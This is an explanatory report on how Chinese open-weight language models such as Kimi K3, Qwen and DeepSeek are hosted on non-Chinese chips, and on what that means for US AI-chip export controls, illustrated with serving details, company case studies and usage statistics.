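# Chinese open-weight AI models on foreign servers, and what they mean for US chip controls

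## Open weights, inference and the case for limiting China's chips

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained numerical parameters for anyone to download, under licences that may carry conditions. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). A company in Virginia or Frankfurt can then run one of their models on its own chips and use or sell the output, without any Chinese hardware.

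Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. One argument for this disputed policy is that it works mainly by limiting how much AI China can run, even if Chinese companies can train good models. Whether running Chinese models on foreign servers weakens that argument depends on whose chips the models need, and for which purposes.

### What it takes to run a model

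A large language model such as Kimi or Claude is essentially a huge collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can predict text well enough to generate it, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The finished weights hold most of what the model has learned.

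Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The software splits the user's text into tokens, units of roughly three-quarters of an English word, and puts them through a long series of multiplications by the weights to predict the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation, so an answer of a thousand words takes some 1,300 rounds. Every round occupies chips, which have to hold the weights in memory, read them and do the arithmetic. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty H200s, one of the stronger chips made by the American company Nvidia.

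Engineers can raise the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Many Chinese developers also use mixture-of-experts, a design that raises output by dividing the weights into groups and using only a few groups for each token. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) links the design's appeal in China to the shortage of chips there. Even with these methods, a chip's output is limited, and for a given model and set-up, twice the traffic needs roughly twice the chip time. Inference capacity is the amount of inference that a company's or a country's available chips can carry out in a given time. Newer uses take up more of it per task, because "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer and AI agents call a model many times in one job.

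Inference requires chips for as long as people use a model, long after its training run has ended. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, says that one Qwen-based model was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens and that China uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day. These figures are only a rough guide to chip demand, because training takes more computation per token than inference and much of the daily traffic probably goes to models far smaller than the flagships. Even so, a country that wants AI in its factories, offices and armed forces needs enough chips to handle that volume every day.

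### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model runs only where its developer allows. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private. Their customers send text to a server through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and get text back. The developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the model. It also needs enough chips, its own or a partner's, to serve everyone it wants to.

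Anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model. The main Chinese developers still sell first-party services, meaning access through their own API, website or app. But a third-party host can load the same weights onto chips it owns or rents and sell access too, and a bank or ministry can self-host, running the model for its own purposes on machines it owns or rents. Neither needs the developer's computing power, and the developer has no practical way to recall files that others have copied.

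Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few prominent models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. Licences also differ. DeepSeek's permissive MIT licence lets others modify and sell the model, while Kimi K3's licence requires large inference businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. A host can still run a model without knowing what its developer trained it on, so the weights are what matter for the question of whose chips are used.

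### US chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports within the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They covered the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them, and cut China off from Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with the connection between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

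In 2023 BIS closed that gap by limiting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Nvidia then announced the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory, a combination that suits inference better than training. Nvidia could sell it in China for over a year. Because the 2023 limits mainly measured processing power, they restricted training more than inference, which weakens the claim that the controls' main effect from the start was to limit deployment. In 2024 BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

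US policy then changed several times. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from getting computing power through third countries. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed American models. In April, the Trump administration required licences for the H20, which all but stopped sales. In May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in August it began granting H20 licences in return for 15% of the proceeds. The larger change came in January 2026, when BIS dropped its presumption that it would deny licences for high-end AI chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) described the new policy as case-by-case review for chips below a higher threshold, which made it possible to license the H200.

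Few of those chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed them into the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without giving a reason. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips held there had already cleared US controls. Beijing's import restrictions therefore caused part of China's chip shortage in late 2026.

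The newest American rule concerns remote access, the use of chips in another country over the internet, usually by renting them from a cloud company. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round the limits on physical shipments. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the controls since 2022 have aimed to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain both to develop and to deploy frontier AI. The new licence requirement depends on which company receives the computing power, regardless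 of whether the model on the chips is Chinese.

### Chinese open-weight releases, from Qwen to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The first controls came a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Chinese laboratories were trying to catch up with ChatGPT while the controls restricted their access to chips. At first, many of them built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Alibaba developed its Qwen family in these years, and DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 and V3 that December. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose performance and low cost surprised investors so much that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. R1 was not the best model available, but Meinhardt and colleagues say that it and V3 appealed to users because they could run and adapt the models freely and cheaply,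 and because the models were good enough for many jobs.

Other releases followed quickly. Alibaba published Qwen3 in April 2025. In June, Baidu opened the weights of Ernie 4.5, although its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in July. Licences also became less restrictive. Alibaba had limited some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research use in 2024, but it released Qwen3 on terms that allow commercial use and redistribution. By December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers and vote. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings, but gaming alone probably does not explain such a broad lead.

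It is unclear how much the chip controls caused this turn to open weights. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), an article by Hugging Face, whose website hosts most of the world's downloadable models, argues that chip scarcity pushed Chinese laboratories towards efficient designs and shared research. Its evidence is mostly the timing of these changes. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, was more cautious, telling *Scientific American* that limited computing power makes an open release more attractive but does not fully explain it.

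In 2026 the models grew much larger. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July, when Alibaba was also promising to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, appeared on 23 October, at first only through Moonshot's own API. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that no model with a planned open release had come so close to the top. For twelve days it was in practice a closed model, and how widely it could be used depended on the chips Moonshot could get. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, and other companies could start to run the model.

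K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model at the start of December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days before each open model's weights became public a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index made for comparisons over time. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and K3.1 Pro 64 days. By 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Anyone who wanted the strongest model they could run on their own machines would therefore have picked a Chinese one, which was about three months behind the best closed model they could rent. The comparison leaves out models that the closed laboratories have built but not released.

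### The deployment-scale argument and the challenge to it

With models this close to the frontier, it is hard to maintain that chip controls have kept China from training good AI. Some supporters of the controls rest their case on quantity instead. The deployment-scale argument, in its barest form, runs as follows:

1. Using AI at scale takes many chips, because every answer uses chip time.
2. China has too few chips to run as much AI as it would like.
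3. US export controls keep China's supply of chips smaller than it would otherwise be.

Therefore the controls limit what China gains from AI, however good its models are.

The first premise follows from the way inference works. The second and third are claims about quantities, and the chips waiting in Hong Kong complicate the third. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it concerns everything China gains from AI and the premises cover only AI that runs on chips under Chinese control. The argument must also assume that China gains from AI only, or mostly, when the AI runs on Chinese-controlled chips.

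Open weights challenge that assumption. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. If the model had been closed and Moonshot had no outside partners, growth would have stopped until the company found more chips. But Moonshot published the weights a week later, which allowed any company with enough hardware to serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. Releasing a model this way means "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" in which others have invested, Chan told Scientific American. If foreigners supply the chips, a Chinese model's reach abroad need not depend on how many chips China has. American controls on what Nvidia may sell to China would then do little to limit that reach, and the model could even run on Nvidia chips in American data centres.

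How much of the deployment-scale argument foreign hosting affects depends on what "gains from AI" means, and the phrase can mean three different things. The simplest is the use of Chinese models abroad, where people outside China send requests to Kimi or Qwen and someone's chips process them. Foreign hosting clearly makes more of this use possible.

Foreign use of a Chinese model does not necessarily give China influence. AI Singapore, a Singaporean national programme, built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on top of Alibaba's Qwen. This may bring Alibaba prestige, or developers across the region who know its technology. It is much less clear whether it gives Alibaba or the Chinese government any hold over Singapore, because AI Singapore can keep its copy of the weights whatever Alibaba does next. Influence may not rise with the amount of use, since limited use in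 an important ministry could bring more of it than wide use elsewhere.

The deployment-scale argument is mostly about the gains from using AI inside China, in industry, research or the armed forces. For example, BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, has built its own model on top of Chinese open-weight ones, and its factories use AI to spot defects on the production line and plan repairs. A server in Ohio that runs Kimi for an American customer doesn't help BOE inspect more panels. The chips for that work have to come from China's own stock, or from machines that Chinese companies rent abroad where the law still allows it.

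## How a Chinese model comes to run on foreign hardware

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face at 11 p.m. Beijing time on 27 July 2026. American and European hosts announced support the same day. Umans, a small self-funded host, had a trial version running before the day ended and put the model on general sale within a week, without any agreement with Moonshot. Umans published its measurements in *Kimi K3 from day zero* (2026), so we can follow the model in some detail from the upload to an answer a customer pays for.

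### From upload to answer

Hosts rarely write their own program to run a model. Many use open-source serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, which loads the weights onto the chips, queues users' requests, runs the calculations and sends back the tokens. K3's design was new enough that this software needed changes to run it on other companies' chips, and Moonshot helped make those changes. Five days before the weights came out, vLLM (2026) announced in *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support on vLLM* that Moonshot had contributed code for reusing earlier calculations when a user sends the same text again. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, also had vLLM support on release day.

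K3 comes as 96 files that total 1.56 terabytes (TB). The download takes about 21 minutes over a data-centre connection of ten gigabits a second, and about a day and a half over a 100-megabit home line. The files come from Hugging Face's servers, not Moonshot's.

An engineer then starts vLLM with a command that gives the model's name and the number of chips. The easiest set-up in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) uses eight B300 chips from Nvidia or eight MI355X chips from AMD, another American company. K3 is too large for one chip, so the software divides it among them. Under tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and all eight work on the same token together, combining their partial results over fast links. Under expert parallelism, each chip holds whole experts, which are the groups of weights in K3's mixture-of-experts design. K3 has 896 experts, so each of eight chips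 can hold 112. The model uses 16 experts for each token, and the software sends the token to the chips that hold them. Tensor parallelism gives each user quicker answers, while expert parallelism produces more tokens from the same chips when many people use the model at once.

The chips handle a request in two stages. During prefill they process the whole prompt at once, limited by how fast they can do arithmetic. During decoding they produce the answer token by token, limited by how fast they can read the weights from memory. Umans got its highest output by running each stage on a separate server.

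Hosts also save the intermediate results of prefill, because AI agents send the whole conversation again at every step. When Umans tested this with a prompt of just over a million tokens, the first token of the answer took 151 seconds to appear. For a follow-up question in the same session, it took two seconds, because the server still had nearly all of the earlier results.

Finally, the host counts the tokens and sends a bill, usually with separate rates for new input, saved input and output. Umans charges $15 per million output tokens for K3. In a deliberately demanding test, two servers with eight B300s each produced 1,163 output tokens a second for 64 simultaneous requests. Running at that rate all day, they would produce about 100 million tokens. At Umans's price, the host would earn about $1,500 a day from output, or roughly $4 an hour for each chip. The host also charges for input,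 but earns nothing when the servers are idle. Since every host can download the same weights, much of the competition between hosts is over how many tokens they can get from a chip and how much of the day they can keep it busy.

### Fitting the weights into memory

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. At that precision K3's weights would take up 5.6 TB. Quantization is the compression of weights to lower precision, by rounding each number so that it needs fewer bits. Moonshot published K3 in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits per parameter plus one shared eight-bit scale factor for every 32 parameters:

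- parameters: 2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 1.40 TB
- scale factors: 2.8 trillion ÷ 32 × 8 bits = 0.09 TB
- total: 1.49 TB

The actual size is slightly larger, at 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *27th July 2026*), presumably because some layers keep a higher precision. Rounding this coarse normally makes a model less accurate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, says that Moonshot ran the later stages of training with the rounding already in place so that the model could adapt to it.

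Nvidia's system guide lists 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory for each chip in the DGX B300, a current eight-chip server, or about 2.3 terabytes (TB) in total. K3's weights would leave about 0.74 TB of that free, or 0.54 TB if the server has only the 2.1 TB listed on Nvidia's product page. The host needs the free space for conversations in progress, and vLLM's engineers describe K3 as barely fitting. K3 would need two of these servers at eight bits per parameter and three at 16 bits.

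All of the weights have to be in memory, even though K3 uses only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, for each token. The next token may use different experts, and loading them from disk each time would be far too slow.

Older chips have less memory. A server with eight B200s, from the generation before the B300, has 1,536 GB, which is 24 GB too little for the weights alone, so a host needs a second server. H200s, the chips waiting in Hong Kong, have 141 GB each, and the set-up that vLLM recommends for them also uses two servers. For a service with many users, NVIDIA's *kimi k3* gives recipes with 32 H200s or 16 of the newer GB200s.

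A set-up that can hold K3 may still be commercially useless. Umans's first set-up, on two B200 servers, could safely handle only two agent sessions at a time. In a later comparison under equal load, Umans got 69 output tokens a second from each B300 and 23 from each B200, while a B300 cost only about 1.4 times as much to rent. Hosts with the newest chips therefore have a large cost advantage. The B300 is well above the performance level at which Washington grants export licences for China, so an American host may be able to serve K3 more cheaply than a company in China that has only older Nvidia chips.

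At the small end of the range, a Qwen model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 4.5 GB at the precision of K3's files. The compressed version fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory. Small models generally use all their weights for every token, so a laptop that reads 100 GB a second from memory can write at most about 22 tokens a second with the 4.5 GB version. That is faster than most people read. The model is much weaker than K3, but it needs no data centre or internet connection, and chip controls have little effect on who can run it.

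### Who owns the chips, handles the data and collects the money

Few organisations run a model as large as K3 on their own machines. The usual ways of using a Chinese open-weight model differ in who supplies the computing power, who handles the text and who bills the user.

| Route | Whose chips run the model | Who handles the prompts | Whom the user pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist host, such as Together AI, Fireworks or Baseten | The host's own, or chips it rents from a cloud company | The host | The host |
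| Managed service from a large cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company's | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Router, such as OpenRouter | Those of the host that the router picks | The router and that host | The router, which pays the host |
| Self-hosting | The user's own, or chips the user rents | The user | The seller or owner of the chips |
| Product built on a derivative, such as Cursor | Those of the product's maker or its host | The maker and its host | The maker |
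| First-party service | The developer's own, or chips it rents | The developer | The developer |

Only users of the first-party service pay the Chinese developer directly. On the other routes, the developer earns money only if it has an agreement with a company between it and the user. Umans describes partner programmes in which a developer briefs chosen hosts before a release and takes a share of their revenue, and it names Fireworks and Baseten as typical partners. Umans has no such deal, so two hosts can sell answers from identical weights when only one of them may owe Moonshot anything. This difference is smaller among the biggest hosts because K3's licence requires large inference businesses to negotiate with Moonshot.

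Specialist hosts often don't own the chips they use. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) describes American-owned data centres that rent capacity to inference companies, which then serve Chinese models to users around the world. It also counts at least 16 hosts for DeepSeek's latest model with headquarters outside China, including Amazon Bedrock. The listing it links to is for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which by its name is a lighter version, and a model as large as K3 may well have fewer hosts. The count also covers only companies, not how much traffic each one carries or where its servers are. Even so, a customer could lose access to several of the 16 hosts and still find the same model elsewhere.

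One way large clouds sell access is through a managed service, in which the cloud company loads the model and the customer sends requests. In February 2026 Amazon added DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Coder to Bedrock, according to Liao's *China AI System #4*. Microsoft and Google also offered DeepSeek-R1 as a managed service. Amazon ran its copy of R1 in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, so a customer in another country who used it would have sent requests to one of those states.

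In the other arrangement, the customer supplies the model. Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on its rented machines and told customers to check that their use complied with Moonshot's licence. Customers of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, upload the weights, and CoreWeave runs them on its Nvidia systems. This is close to self-hosting, except that the cloud company maintains the hardware.

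Some hosts are based in Europe. Nebius, a cloud company in Amsterdam, announced support for K3 on the day of its release, as did Fireworks and Baseten, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026), in *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3*. Nebius also has data centres in the United States, so the models it hosts may not run in Europe. Public institutions can run the models too. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, explains how to run an earlier, smaller Kimi model on a single server with eight H200s.

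Routers make it harder to see where a model runs. A programmer who uses OpenRouter names a model in the request, and the router sends the request to one of the companies that offer that model. Liao notes that those companies can include Chinese developers. A customer who wants to keep data out of China therefore has to tell the router which hosts it may use.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The best-documented American cases come from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published in November 2026. Their committees had spent seven months investigating how three companies used Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen regard this use as a danger, but the facts about it come largely from the companies' own documents, written answers and briefings. The cases, which the committees call illustrative,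 can't show how common such use is.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the servers belong to a service provider based in the United States. Airbnb said it had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid any.

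DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses a wider range. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. At that minimum, 25 families would total just $125,000, so many of these may be small projects. Counting by computing costs suggests that DoorDash pays for the computing itself. It too said that it had paid no Chinese developer.

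DoorDash uses a Chinese model for at least some of its software development. In July 2026 its co-founder Andy Fang said the company had added Kimi K2.6 to its internal code-review system, according to *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI*, from the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). DoorDash's own routing service gives lower-level tasks to K2.6. *因使用中国Kimi写代码* (Yang, 2026) reports Fang's claim that in internal tests K2.6 combined with Anthropic's Fable 5 beat a pair of older Anthropic models and cost less. In that combination, K2.6 does the cheaper part of a job and Fable 5, a closed American model, does the rest.

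In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2, a product built on a derivative of an open Chinese model. The company advertised performance close to that of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models at a much lower price. Anysphere later acknowledged that the base was Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The committees say this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Composer 2 is a proprietary American model. Anysphere decides where it runs, and programmers who use it see only the Cursor name. Airbnb and DoorDash gave the assurance that no Chinese developer had received money, which leaves open whether Anysphere paid Moonshot.

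DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Dependence on a model seems to come mainly from the software a company has built around it.

### Why buyers prefer a host outside China

For large companies, the main reason to avoid a Chinese developer's own service is probably where their data goes. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) distinguished between running a model on infrastructure a company controls and using it through a remote API, where prompts and other information may pass to outside systems. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when the model runs on American servers. Customers of Fireworks or Amazon still send their prompts to another company,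 but that company is subject to American law.

Liao argues that large companies choose Amazon, Microsoft or Google for convenience, because a managed service comes with one bill and with security and audit arrangements they have already approved. Liao infers this from what the cloud providers advertise, not from a survey of buyers, but it fits how large companies usually buy software.

Price explains well why a company would choose a Chinese model over an American closed one, but less clearly why it would run that model through an American host. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". But Liao expects the customers who care most about cost to be among those who go directly to the Chinese developer. An American host doesn't have to recover the cost of training the model, but it still has to pay for chips and make a profit, and a developer that wants market share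 can charge less than the host would need to.

Other hosts can also offer more capacity. A customer who can choose among several hosts is less exposed to a shortage like the one that made Moonshot turn away new subscribers in July. A router can switch to another host when one fails.

Speed also varies between hosts because they run the model differently. One technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead and lets the large one check them all at once. In vLLM's test, on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. When Umans tried a similar method on eight simultaneous agent sessions, its total output fell by 27%. Both results are plausible, because chips serving few users have spare capacity for checking guesses that turn out wrong, while on a busy server that checking takes time from other customers.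 A buyer therefore has to test a host under realistic conditions to know what speed to expect.

Companies that run the weights themselves also gain control over the model. Airbnb, for example, could train Qwen further for its own support work. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it.

### Where foreign hosting breaks down

The largest models are too big for many would-be hosts to run. A small business can run an eight-billion-parameter Qwen on a laptop, but K3 requires at least eight of the newest Nvidia chips or their AMD equivalent, and vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a deployment guide, recommends several servers for real production traffic. Companies can buy the hardware. Dell, for instance, lists a server with B300s as suitable for K3. But the server is worth its price only if the owner has enough work to keep it busy, so most users of the largest models will probably rent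 from a host or a cloud. As Chinese flagship models grow, fewer companies can practically run them, even though anyone is legally allowed to.

A host can also run the right weights badly. The vLLM guide describes a combination of settings on AMD chips under which two parts of the software may use different arrangements of the weights and "corrupt output without an error". The server would keep answering, and the host would keep charging customers. K3 also sometimes writes instructions to other programs in the wrong format for vLLM's software, so the guide advises hosts to check the instructions and retry if necessary. If a host skips this check, the model will fail at agent work more often than it should.

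Umans found smaller differences of this kind in its tests. K3 passed all 44 of the company's checks on using outside tools when it ran on vLLM, and 42 on the SGLang set-up that went into production, where it failed the same case in two modes. Umans also found that one setting cut the longest pause between two tokens from about 22 seconds to just over one. Hosts can also cause differences by compressing a model more than its developer intended, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat.

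Buyers can't easily see any of this, since every host sells the result under the same name. Users may blame the model for a host's mistakes, so Moonshot AI has an interest in how hosts run it. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* links to a "Kimi Vendor Verifier", subtitled "Rebuilding the Chain of Trust".

The firmest limit on foreign hosts is that they can run only the models they can download. Before Moonshot published the weights of K3, and again before it published those of K3.1 Pro, foreign hosts could offer only the previous version, however many chips they had. If a developer stopped publishing weights, hosts could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but customers who wanted the newest one would have to go to the developer, which would need enough chips to serve them.

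## How much use there is and whose chips carry it

Nobody publishes figures for the total use of Chinese models outside China, and most companies that run them keep their traffic private. Researchers have to work from partial counts: files downloaded, models built on other models, tokens sent through model routers, and models named in scientific papers. All of these show Chinese developers leading the open-weight field. They show much less about whose chips run the models, which matters more for the chip controls.

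### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most careful count of downloads, tracking about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. A year earlier the Chinese total was 97 million, well behind the American one.

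A download here means any request for a model's files on Hugging Face's servers. A software company whose automated tests fetch a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and serves it to 50,000 employees adds one. Lambert and Brand warn that bots and test systems inflate the totals, especially for small models, and that cloud companies keep their own copies of popular weights and rarely need to fetch them again. The count also leaves out downloads from other websites, such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

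About three-quarters of all downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, roughly the size that fits on a laptop. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and its lead comes mainly from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were downloaded as many times as all models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

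Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with what is normal for its size. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the normal number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than normal. So the Chinese lead in downloads is mainly in models that need very little hardware. People may use the large Chinese models more than their downloads suggest, because most users run them through a host, which may download the weights only once.

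Derivatives are a better sign of what developers choose to build on. Someone who publishes a modified model on Hugging Face can tag it with the name of the original. Lambert and Brand count these tags, leaving out models with five or fewer downloads and copies only converted to another file format. Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, nearly all of them from Qwen.

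A student's weekend experiment and a company's main product each add one to this count. The count also omits derivatives that their makers never upload to Hugging Face, such as Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi and may well have handled more work than thousands of the published derivatives.

### Tokens through routers

Token counts measure use more closely. OpenRouter publishes weekly rankings of the models its customers call, and Chinese models have led them since the spring of 2026. In the week of 23 to 29 November, the router handled 252 trillion tokens. The seven Chinese models in its top ten processed 166 trillion of these (66%) and the three American ones processed 18 trillion, according to *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The rest went to models outside the top ten, for which the article gives no breakdown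 by country.

In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund of the research firm Sacra estimates that Chinese open models grew from about 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025 to more than half by the summer of 2026. In the second week of September, they had 61 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 20th Straight Week* (2026).

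Much of the latest growth comes from one model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 100 trillion tokens in the last week of November, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. The totals can also jump within days. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) put the leading Chinese models at 111 trillion tokens one week earlier.

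Most of this text comes from automated use rather than people chatting. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) sorts customers' access keys by behavior, such as how often they use tools and how quickly their requests follow one another. In November, keys that behaved like AI agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests. An average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human one, because agents resend the conversation at every step. A few thousand busy agents can therefore send more tokens than a very large number of people, so a model's share of tokens may be very different from its share of users or of finished work.

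Open-weight models from all countries handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week of November, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of customers' spending. The difference comes mostly from price. Asplund describes developers moving easier tasks to cheap open models and keeping expensive closed ones for hard tasks. Liu finds the same pattern in coding, the largest category of spending, where seven of the ten highest-earning models are foreign and three are Chinese.

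OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of AI users either. A company that signs up with a router probably wants to compare models and switch often. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, who has followed the rankings, describes the lead among open models passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and then to several others within about a year. A large company with a contract at one cloud provider would switch more slowly. Cost-sensitive programmers are probably heavily over-represented, which favours Chinese models. The weekly rankings don't separate customers by country, so they don't show how much American companies use Chinese models. Some of the traffic may come from China.

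Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and runs an AI gateway, found that open-weight models handled 56% of its tokens in August 2026, the first time they had a majority there. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token fell by 23% in the same month. The shift towards open weights is therefore not limited to OpenRouter. But Vercel's data are only a partial check on OpenRouter's, because the 56% includes American and European open models, and Vercel's customers, like OpenRouter's, are developers who pick their models by name.

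### Models in research papers

Scientists usually report which model they used, so their papers offer a measure of use that doesn't depend on any company's sales. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for model names. Trained classifiers then removed papers that only mentioned a model, along with statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

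Papers that rely on just one model family are the most useful group, because the researchers had to choose which one to use. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used OpenAI's GPT models, 22% used Qwen and 3% used DeepSeek. Among papers with several model families, 65% included GPT and 62% included Qwen, but many of those papers compare models, so they may test Qwen without relying on it.

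After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin found that 37% of those with a Chinese institution among their affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. In the latter group, 18.5% used an open-weight model from outside China, twice the share that used a Chinese one. Much of Qwen's use in science therefore comes from Chinese researchers. The 9% share abroad is still substantial, but it is far below the 66% in OpenRouter's rankings.

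The two figures measure different things, so neither can be used to correct the other. A paper counts once no matter how much text its authors ran through a model, and publication lags behind use by months. Dunivin's categories also don't show whether a scientist ran Qwen on a university's machines or sent requests to Alibaba. Still, for use outside China, the study is the clearest evidence that a lead on a router may not hold elsewhere.

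### Traffic outside the public counts

Closed American services are much larger than the routers. In October 2025, OpenAI's API handled an average of 8.6 trillion tokens a day, compared with about one trillion for OpenRouter, according to a16z's *State of AI*. The OpenAI figure excludes ChatGPT. OpenRouter had grown to 36 trillion tokens a day by late November 2026, but OpenAI has also grown, so the old ratio no longer holds. Tunguz judged in June 2026 that open models were still only a fraction of all inference.

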